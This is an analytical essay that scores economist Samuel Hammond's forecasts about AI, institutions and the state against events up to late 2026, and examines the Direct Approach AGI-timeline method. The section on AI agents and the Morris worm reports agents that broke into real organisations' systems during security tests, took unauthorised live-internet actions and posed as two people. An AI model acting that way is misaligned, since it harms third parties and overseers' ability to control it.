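# Samuel Hammond's forecasts of how AI will change government and institutions

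## Hammond's essays and the theory behind the forecasts

Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington, D.C., who writes about the effects of artificial intelligence on government and other institutions. Since 2023 he has forecast that AI will match people at most tasks around 2029, that governments will adapt to it too slowly, and that public functions will shift into private hands over a long period. He focuses on what he calls second-order effects. He points out that early worries about the internet centred on identity theft and cybercrime, but its larger consequences were political, including the fall of governments in the Arab Spring. He expects AI to follow the same pattern with more force.

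Hammond came to the subject from libertarianism. He writes that he was "an anarchist through my teenage years" and later concluded that individual liberty depends on a capable state. FAI's biography of Hammond (2026) lists earlier posts as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. At FAI he was director of AI policy and chief economist until November 2026, when the foundation renamed its AI programme. He signed *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* as "SI Policy Director". By "Super Intelligence" he means persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and he counts today's leading models among them. His definition is looser than the common one, which is AI far beyond human ability in all areas.

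His main text is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part series he wrote for his newsletter, Second Best. FAI's copies of the parts are dated 23 August, 28 August and 11 September 2023. In 2024 he followed it with *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list of short claims in ten groups, one of which is headed "Technological transitions cause regime changes". *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), published in March, returns to the theory at greater length. It uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work.

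Hammond also promised a Part IV on how political leaders could reform institutions in step with AI. There is no sign that he published it, and the Tech Policy Podcast episode on the essays links to only three parts. The 2025 paper covers some of what Part IV was meant to address. It recommends technical safeguards, human oversight inside automated agencies and rules that adapt as the technology changes.

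### The x-ray glasses

Part I opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, including in old photographs and videos. Someone might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch a cancer early. But privacy and physical security collapse, even though nobody has broken into anything, because people had built their homes, clothes and habits around what the naked eye can see.

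Hammond describes three ways society could respond. People can change their norms, for instance by accepting nudity. They can protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the state can ban or restrict the glasses, which requires officials with the power to inspect everyone's eyewear. He calls this an "x-ray Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. He rules out a voluntary agreement not to wear the glasses because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do, so everyone ends up wearing them even if all would have preferred a world without them.

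The glasses stand for AI, which extracts information from data that people had treated as noise. Hammond's examples include software that locates bodies by how they disturb WiFi signals, identifies people by their gait, and recovers what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. The analogy exaggerates how suddenly AI arrives, which matters later in the argument. Everybody gets the glasses at once, whereas AI capabilities arrive one at a time and reach some users years before others, so society can adapt in ways it could not overnight.

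Hammond borrows an idea from the writer Nassim Taleb to explain why rare misuse of AI would change the rules for everybody. Taleb's idea is that a small minority can set the terms for a whole population when the consequences of ignoring it are intolerable. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American society hardened airports, expanded surveillance, and got used to both. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate of 1,600 extra traffic deaths in the following year among people who drove because they were afraid to fly. The security measures remained after the fear faded. If AI spreads comparable risks to parks, shops and schools, he argues, more of those places will operate like airports.

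### From transaction costs to a weaker state

The glasses example shows why institutions come under pressure. Part II uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to explain the direction in which they then change. A company can buy what it needs from outside contractors or make it in-house. Buying carries transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, monitoring their work and enforcing the agreement. Where those costs are high and trust is low, a company does better to bring the work inside a hierarchy, where managers can supervise and direct it. The boundary of the firm therefore lies where using the market starts to cost more than managing the work internally.

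Hammond applies the same reasoning to states. In principle, a government could create property rights over the air and let polluters and residents negotiate, but so many parties would be involved that a tax on pollution is cheaper. On this view, many public functions exist because private bargaining over them costs too much. If a technology cuts the cost of bargaining and monitoring, the efficient division of labour between state and market changes. Institutions adjust with a lag. A company that draws its boundaries badly loses money and goes under, while the pressures on a government are weaker and come from bondholders, emigrating workers and capital, and occasionally revolt.

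Hammond cites as evidence a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times, so the economists could compare how government grew as each area became easier to supervise from the centre. Hammond reports that the bureaucracy grew when politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and that where monitoring was hard, the state stayed small and relied on personal trust.

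This finding supports half of the theory. It ties the size of the state to monitoring costs, as Coase's logic suggests, but lower costs made the American state bigger, whereas Hammond expects AI to make liberal states relatively weaker. He recognizes this difficulty and leaves the size of the future bureaucracy open. Officials might write far more detailed rules, or software might automate compliance and leave agencies with few staff. He needs two further premises to conclude that the state will become relatively weaker.

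Hammond argues that the most intrusive monitoring would move into private hands, partly because constitutional rights restrict governments more than companies. If a nearly perfect lie detector existed, the Fifth Amendment would protect a defendant from having to take the test, but it would not restrain a private organisation. American law does forbid most employers to demand polygraph tests, but Hammond answers that nobody could enforce the ban once a hidden recording of an employee's face was enough to detect a lie.

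The other premise is that AI spreads much faster through the private sector than through government. Hammond writes that the two premises together "suggest a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

The argument depends mostly on the premise about speed, and Part II gives no data for it. The nineteenth century is an awkward precedent because private companies built most of America's railways and telegraph lines and used them first, and the federal bureaucracy grew anyway. By 2025 Hammond and his co-authors had made the claim conditional, saying that the state loses legitimacy and capacity if AGI spreads faster among individuals and civil society groups than within governments. Bullock and colleagues do give an example of a government failing to use a tool that works. In one field evaluation, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed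 that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

They also describe opposite effects. Electronic payments made economic activity easier for the state to monitor and helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while Bitcoin gave money launderers new options. Easier monitoring can also make old laws harsher. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Many human drivers do the same and police usually let them, but the regulator could see every instance in the software, so it enforced the rule in full.

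Hammond's conclusion is about relative state capacity. A government's ability to carry out what it decides may grow in absolute terms while companies and individuals gain power faster. An increase in tax audits therefore wouldn't refute him, and a decrease might only reflect a cut to the tax agency's budget.

### Two ways out of the narrow corridor

Hammond fits these pressures into a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where a strong state and a strong society hold each other in check. A state that overpowers society becomes despotic, while one that is too weak cannot protect its citizens. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is decentralised and orderly, with Afghanistan, where a weak state allowed the Taliban to impose order by force.

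According to Bullock and colleagues, the corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to expand their power. The point of balance also differs from country to country, so one nation cannot simply copy another's institutions. New technology can also shift the balance from outside, and institutions then have to adapt just to maintain it.

Hammond thinks AI could push a country in either of two directions. One is what he calls an AI Leviathan, which would restore order through constant surveillance and social scoring. The other is fragmentation, in which old institutions fail and organisations built around AI replace them. In Part III, he calls this second future techno-feudalism. Private bodies would provide security, rules and other public goods to people who agree to their terms and stay within their boundaries. He sees small versions in homeowners' associations, in casinos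 that track how much their guests drink, and above all in airports. Such bodies owe their customers fewer rights than a state owes its citizens and can exclude people, but competition gives them a reason to keep their promises. Customers who dislike the terms can leave, at least while there is somewhere better to go.

Hammond prefers a course between the two, in which governments adopt AI themselves, give up functions it makes obsolete, and negotiate what he calls a new social contract.

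Hammond warns of both too much state and too little, so almost any news fits his theory, from a new surveillance programme to a court that cannot cope with its caseload. The theory is testable only where he predicts a direction, as he does for the United States. Part III sets out a default scenario, with dates, in which the US government changes little or not at all and the country drifts towards fragmentation. Stronger federal control over AI companies would count against that scenario, even though it would fit his warning about Leviathan.

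### Ride-hailing as a small regime change

Hammond illustrates the process with taxis. Cities used to license them because a passenger on the kerb could not judge a driver's quality or bargain over a fair price. Smartphones eased these problems. Apps matched riders with drivers directly, ratings and tracking took over some of the functions of licensing, and software set prices according to demand. Hammond calls the result a "microcosmic regime change", using "regime change" for any replacement of one governing arrangement by another, from taxi licensing to a whole state.

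Hammond writes that taxis in New York City went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and that governance passed from a public commission to competing private platforms. Both percentages are his round numbers, and he does not specify which five years he means. The starting figure also depends on which trips are counted. New Yorkers rode in livery and black cars before the apps arrived, and including those trips would lower the taxis' initial share. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission publishes trip records for taxis and app services, so a precise version of the claim would be easy to check.

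His account of governance is weaker. The apps took over matching, pricing and much of the quality control, and they broke the taxi owners' hold on the market, but the commission then extended its authority over them. It licenses app drivers and their vehicles as well as yellow cabs. In 2018 the city froze most new licences for app vehicles, and the commission set minimum pay for app drivers. If the taxi trade is a guide to what AI will do elsewhere, it suggests that private platforms can stay ahead of a public regulator for several years, but it does not settle what the regulator will do after that.

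### The printing press

The historical support for the theory comes from the printing press. Hammond's "null hypothesis" in Part III is that the spread of powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as printing was. Statisticians normally use that term for an assumption of no effect that a researcher tries to overturn, but Hammond starts by assuming a very large effect, so the analogy needs its own evidence.

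Part I takes the English Civil War as its main case. Hammond notes that the printing press was by then two centuries old, and explains the delay by saying that the war came when printed output reached a threshold and began to grow explosively. The King James Bible appeared in 1611, about thirty years before the war, and the first regular English newspaper in 1665. He argues that cheap print let religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament was contesting the authority of the Crown.

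Hammond wrongly dates the collapse of legal control of the press to 1643, a year after the English Civil War began. Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the court that enforced censorship, in 1641, and brought licensing back in 1643. The earlier date puts the flood of pamphlets just before the war, as his argument requires.

That falls short of showing that print caused the war, since print could have spread a quarrel about religion without starting it. Hammond himself calls the causes "complex and manifold". The historian Conrad Russell, in *The Causes of the English Civil War* (1990), stressed the strain of ruling England, Scotland and Ireland under one crown, religious division, and the failing royal finances.

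If a technology can take two centuries to reach its threshold, the printing press analogy does not help date events to the 2030s. Hammond said in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that the transition after AGI will probably be "much more compressed in time". That may be right, but it depends on the speed of AI and not on anything in the seventeenth century. The analogy also differs from his forecasts in its outcome. Hammond says printing led through civil wars to the consolidation of the nation-state, whereas in his default scenario the modern state fragments, and he says parts of that process will look like the nineteenth and twentieth centuries in reverse. The press is therefore a precedent for upheaval but not for fragmentation, which Hammond has to support with his argument about transaction costs alone.

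### How to score the forecasts

Hammond offers the default scenario as "informed speculation", useful "if only for scenario planning", and attaches no probabilities to it, so its accuracy can't be scored numerically. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

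The 2024 theses pose a related problem because many state only that something "may" or "could" happen. *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*, a detailed reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees with 71 of the 95 and disagrees with 23. It then lowers the agreement figure to about 60% for the non-trivial statements, because some theses are close to plain facts and others are hedged. These figures measure agreement in 2024 and don't show how accurate the theses are in 2026.

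What remains is to compare each claim with events up to December 2026 and give it one of five verdicts:

- Happened: the event occurred, at roughly the scale and within the period that Hammond gave.
- Partly happened: one separable part of the claim came true, or the event occurred on a clearly smaller scale.
- Did not happen: the period is over without the event, or events have already gone the opposite way.
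- Not yet due: the period is still running. The first stretch of the default scenario lasts until the end of 2027, so a claim from it that has not come true by December 2026 usually belongs here.
- Too vague: no observation would settle it. Hammond calls it "certain" that the US government of 2040 will look as different to people today as that of the 1940s would have looked to people before industrialisation. Even in 2040, nobody will be able to measure that.

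Hammond's scenario assumes that the United States does not reform its government. If it does, a failed prediction about overwhelmed agencies would be little evidence against the theory. Claims about the technology itself, such as the date of AGI, depend much less on this assumption and can be judged whether or not the government reforms.

Another test is whether a claim was already true when Hammond wrote it. He acknowledges that robotaxis were already carrying passengers in several places in September 2023. He also concedes that versions of the private, AI-run services he predicts "already exist, but are either low-tech or highly concierge". The test for those services is whether they have become cheap and common enough since 2023 to draw people away from public provision.

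## What he said would happen between 2024 and 2027

The default scenario begins with the years 2024 to 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's copy of Part III covers them in four short paragraphs containing seven claims. The period ends in about a year, at the end of 2027.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most internet content becomes synthetic and shared narratives break down | AI text is on about a quarter of web pages and makes up about half of new articles | Not yet due, and unlikely; too vague on narratives |
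| 2. News media and Hollywood are the first to fight AI | Well over 100 US copyright suits, but programmers and artists sued earlier | Partly happened |
| 3. AI automates office work, with an effect like 1990s downsizing | A quarter of US businesses use AI; no broad displacement of workers | Partly happened |
| 4. AI agents leak and spread malware like the Morris worm | Agents attacked outside systems during tests, but did not spread | Partly happened |
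| 5. Countries nationalise computing and telecoms, and the internet fragments | Tighter controls on chips, very little nationalisation | Not yet due |
| 6. Platforms shut out bots and discussion moves to secure channels | More barriers to bots; proof of being human is rare | Partly happened |
| 7. Science starts to accelerate | Clear in mathematics, harder to measure elsewhere | Happened |

### Synthetic content

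Hammond wrote that within a few years "the vast majority of content on the internet becomes synthetic". In the largest measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran the pages through software that detects AI writing, then corrected the results for human text it wrongly flags and AI text it misses. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

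The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, it would reach about 35% at the end of 2027. That rate would have to more than double immediately for AI text to reach even half of all pages by then.

The Pew Research Center published a much lower figure from the same archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The figure is probably lower partly because Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, without Visokay and colleagues' correction for missed AI text. Pew's focus on English doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

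Both samples contain many pages older than ChatGPT, so they understate AI's share of new writing. When Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure rose to more than a third. The marketing agency Graphite used three detectors to check 55,400 English-language pages, including only articles and list-style posts. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite found that AI wrote most of the text in 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that the share has stayed near half since early 2025. Hammond's expectation was common at the time. In 2022 the European police agency Europol published an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

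People also see less of this material than its volume suggests. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them, and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group but only 11.6% in the most connected one. The gap is wider in music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI tracks made up more than half of the streaming service's daily uploads at their peak in June 2026, but account for only 1–3% of listening. It also reports that fraudsters generated up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025. The listening share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. None of these studies covers video or social media posts, where the AI share could be different.

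Hammond gave no measure for the breakdown of shared narratives. The 2026 US midterm elections offer some evidence, because campaigns used AI advertising on a large scale for the first time. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on AI ads in 2024, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure. After the election, Deck (2026) cited a total of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

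These totals are probably too low. The researchers find AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls its count a minimum. Even so, AI ads were a small part of campaign advertising. The project had found just under $80 million of spending on them by early September, while Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put spending on all political advertising at almost $3 billion by 9 August.

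Spending also doesn't measure what voters believed. Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, but he was describing a future risk. Shortly before the vote, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the electoral and social effects were still unknown.

### News media, Hollywood and copyright

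Hammond expected news organisations and Hollywood to be "the first to Jihad against AI" because of "the twilight of copyright" and the disruption of their distribution. When he published Part III in September 2023, Hollywood's writers had already been on strike since May and its actors since July, and both unions wanted limits on AI. But others sued first. Programmers sued over GitHub's coding assistant in November 2022, and visual artists sued the image company Stability AI in January 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Disney and Universal first sued an AI company, Midjourney, in June 2025.

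Hammond was right that the conflict would grow. *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists 128 American suits as of 19 July 2026. Copyhype (2026), a blog on copyright law, reported in June that nearly 400 local newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Columbia Journalism Review lists further suits against OpenAI by news publishers from Brazil, Canada, Denmark and India. Some news companies licensed their journalism instead, as News Corp did with OpenAI in 2024.

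Copyright itself has held up better than "twilight" suggests. The main legal question is whether training an AI model counts as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarised the first three rulings:

- In the case against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool, the court rejected fair use.
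- In the authors' case against Anthropic, the judge accepted training as fair use but not the company's library of pirated books.
- In a similar case against Meta, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors had argued their case poorly.

A federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the dispute with Anthropic on 20 July 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and notes that several appeals followed. The money compensates authors for piracy. An earlier ruling in the case had allowed AI companies to train on books they buy, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), so the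 settlement doesn't require them to license the books they train on.

In September an appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate decision on AI training and fair use. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the decision as a warning to chatbot makers, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. But in February the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) had seen judges moving towards treating the training of general-purpose models as "highly transformative", which favours fair use. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concluded in November that the courts had not settled the matter.

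Hammond also said the coming fight would resemble the "techlash", the 2010s backlash against technology companies, but would be much stronger. By 2026 the opposition had spread well beyond the media. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. Hammond does not mention the dispute over data centres in his account of these years.

### Office work and jobs

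Third, Hammond claimed that language models would automate "make-work, data collection, and regulatory compliance", and would fit into existing processes more easily than earlier business software. Adoption has been quick. Fortune, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The overall figure was below 4% when Hammond wrote, though some of the rise is due to the bureau since broadening its survey question.

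Some of this use is the routine work Hammond had in mind. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a 404 Media report on leaked recordings from the consultancy Accenture. In them, a manager said that non-engineers were responsible for much of the company's AI use, and a colleague joked about the cost of using AI to convert PDF files.

The financial results are weaker. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown since the previous survey. These results are self-reported, and some companies may not be able to separate AI's effect on profit from other factors. Still, if AI fitted into existing work as easily as Hammond expected, more companies should have seen a measurable gain as adoption rose.

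His comparison with the downsizing of the late 1990s suggests heavy layoffs at particular companies without a fall in total employment. AT&T, IBM and other large American companies cut tens of thousands of jobs in the 1990s, many of them in offices and middle management, yet unemployment fell to about 4% by 2000.

The best evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young workers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to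 AI.

The Canadian result suggests that employers became more reluctant to hire young people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy. A general slump alone would not produce the gap that the Stanford economists found between workers more and less exposed to AI, but other causes could if they affected the more exposed occupations. Software companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. The two countries may also differ.

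Neither study shows a downsizing wave. The 1990s cuts removed established employees, including many managers, whereas the Stanford result is about people starting their careers. Hammond was right that automation would spread in offices, but he has so far been wrong about the form its economic effect would take.

### AI agents and the Morris worm

Hammond predicted that several "weakly agentic AIs" would leak onto the internet and infect computers with intelligent malware. He uses "agentic" to mean able to pursue a goal through a series of actions. He compared this to the Morris worm of November 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disrupted an estimated 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

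In 2026 AI agents did attack real organisations by accident, in cases that Willison tracks on his weblog. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Several happened during security tests run by an outside company, Irregular, whose supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one test, the imaginary target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

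A related incident occurred in July at the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. In 122 attempts at two security exercises, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, some of them against real people and organisations. It said that these actions failed and that it knew of no resulting harm. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

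These incidents fulfil part of the claim, since agents got beyond their intended limits and, in some cases, into other organisations' computers. Unlike a worm, however, the agents were working on tasks that testers had given them, and Willison describes no case in which a model installed copies of itself on the machines it reached. The largest models need specialised hardware that most computers lack, which makes it hard for them to spread as Morris's small program did. This is less of an obstacle for smaller open-weight models, which also do not have to leak because their developers publish them.

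A real worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in September 2025 and compromised more than 500 software packages. It was a conventional program, not an AI agent, although the security company Palo Alto Networks judged that its author had probably used a language model to write part of it.

AI has had a clearer effect on the discovery of security flaws. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Defenders find many of these flaws in order to fix them, and VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4%, the same share as before. Because the total has doubled, that still means about twice as many exploited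 flaws, or roughly 1,400 in 2026.

### Control of computing

Hammond expected the value of AI and the spread of cyberattacks to cause "a global rush to nationalize compute and telecommunications infrastructure". Governments have mostly restricted what private owners may sell, and to whom, rather than taking ownership themselves.

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Both sets of rules leave the chips, data centres and models with their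 existing owners.

There are a few cases of state ownership. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on its board. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched the same year to build data centres. Neither fits Hammond's forecast of governments taking over existing infrastructure, because the Intel stake is a minority holding and Humain's data centres are new. No government of a large Western economy has made a comparable move on telephone or internet networks.

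The internet has fragmented further in some countries, but for reasons other than AI. In Russia, war and political control are better explanations. The government restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and required sellers to install a state-backed messaging app, Max, on new phones. It has also repeatedly shut down mobile internet, which officials justify as a defence against Ukrainian drones.

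### Bots and proof of personhood

The sixth claim was partly true when Hammond made it. X ended free access for automated programs in February 2023, and Reddit began charging for large-scale access that July. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services to about a fifth of websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites that newly join its network. Deezer labels AI tracks, and in July 2026 it announced that it would delete those that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months. Cloudflare stops programs from collecting text and Deezer filters what people upload, but neither checks whether there is a human behind an account.

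For that purpose Hammond predicted "zero-knowledge protocols", cryptographic methods that let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For instance, they could prove that an account belongs to a real person without disclosing which one. The best-known attempt is World, formerly Worldcoin, which launched in July 2023 and which Hammond mentions in Part III. It scans people's irises to make sure that each person registers only once. By spring 2025 World had verified about 12 million of the more than five billion people who use the internet. The need for such systems has become easier to see. Willison reports that in the British tests one agent posed online as two different people.

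Hammond also expected discussion to shift "hard" into secure channels such as Signal or Telegram. Private messaging has grown, but it was already widespread. WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, had two billion users in 2020 and more than three billion in 2025. Telegram is a poor example of a secure channel because its group chats lack this kind of encryption. No one has good measurements of how much public discussion has moved to private groups, or of whether bots drove it there.

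### Science

Hammond's last claim for the period is that science "starts accelerating", an easy standard that mathematics has met. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems. Willison reports that there had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade.

In other sciences the usual evidence is the number of publications, which is a poor guide to the pace of discovery. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because productive scientists may be more likely to take up new tools. The figures also include older forms of machine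 learning as well as language models. Research that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower, so AI may be speeding up work on questions that already have plenty of data while drawing scientists away from others.

Hammond added that society would come to feel "infinitely less legible, as if hidden behind digital hills", which no measurement could confirm or refute.

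## When human-level AI arrives and how controllable it is

The 2028 to 2031 part of Hammond's default scenario begins with a forecast that by 2029 developers would be able to "brute-force" an AGI that could pass for a person at most tasks. Most of the scenario's later events depend on this forecast. Hammond took the date from the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that the research institute Epoch AI published in 2023.

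### The Direct Approach

Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The researchers estimated the constants as *A* ≈ 406, *B* ≈ 411, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

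Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, translated loss into something easier to picture. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, equal on average to the last two terms of the formula. Call their sum Δ. A judge who uses every clue perfectly needs about 1.76/Δ tokens to become 90% sure. Real judges miss most of the clues, so the number of tokens they need, *k*, includes a slowdown factor *s*:

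*k* ≈ 1.76 × *s*/Δ

If *k* exceeds the length of the whole task, Barnett and Besiroglu treat the model as at least as competent as a person. But a model can be that competent without resembling a person, just as a program can play Go superbly in a way no human would. The method therefore estimates how much computing power would be enough, and a developer might need far less.

Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its formula, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which makes Δ about 0.25. A perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to identify its writing. With Epoch AI's middle guess of 53 for *s*, a human expert would need about 380, or a few paragraphs. Epoch AI set its target for *k* at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper, because it thought AI that could automate science would transform the economy. Reaching the middle of that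 range requires a Δ about 55 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces Δ by only 30%, so this would take roughly 10³⁵ operations, compared with 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Barnett's own central estimate, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ with the algorithms of 2022.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates when a training run will meet this requirement. It starts from a cost of $61 million for the largest training run in 2023, then projects growth in spending, cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms. It also lowers the requirement somewhat, because imitating people perfectly is harder than doing their work.

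Hammond chose the earlier of two dates from the results. In an October 2023 interview, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he said Epoch AI's single most likely year was 2029 but its median was about 2036. Part III gives only 2029. He justified the choice by saying the researchers themselves leaned towards 2029 or 2030. But *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model's default settings did not represent the staff's overall view, and Barnett thought the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting. In October 2023, after Part III appeared, Epoch AI raised its assumption about annual growth in training budgets from 34–91% to 146–246%. Its page now gives a median of 2029, with a 10% chance of a date after 2084.

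The answer also depends heavily on how good human judges are and how long an AI must fool them, neither of which anyone has measured. Convergence Analysis's *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) varied both, starting from a version of the forecasting model with a median of 2033.

| Assumption | Median year |
|---|---|
| Default settings (slowdown factor of 7 to 433) | 2033 |
| Better judges (slowdown factor of 5 to 100) | 2039 |
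| The model must convince judges for ten times as much text | 2057 |
| Nearly perfect judges (slowdown factor of 2 to 5) | 2076 |

### The date and the route in late 2026

It is too soon to judge the 2029 forecast, which once seemed early but is now typical among people who run AI laboratories. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). His definition of AGI is more demanding, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both men have a commercial interest in the subject. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses reasons why AGI could still be far off, and notes that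 AI struggles to run a business.

Hammond expected the first AGI to be a gigantic, "grossly inefficient" model, and in the 2023 interview he called computing power "the main unlock". However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

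Comparing that figure with Barnett's estimate requires adjusting for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Over four years that is a gain of about 1,300 times, so 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieve as much as roughly 10²⁹ in 2022. This is still below the bottom of Barnett's range, yet the models already outperform most experts at some kinds of work.

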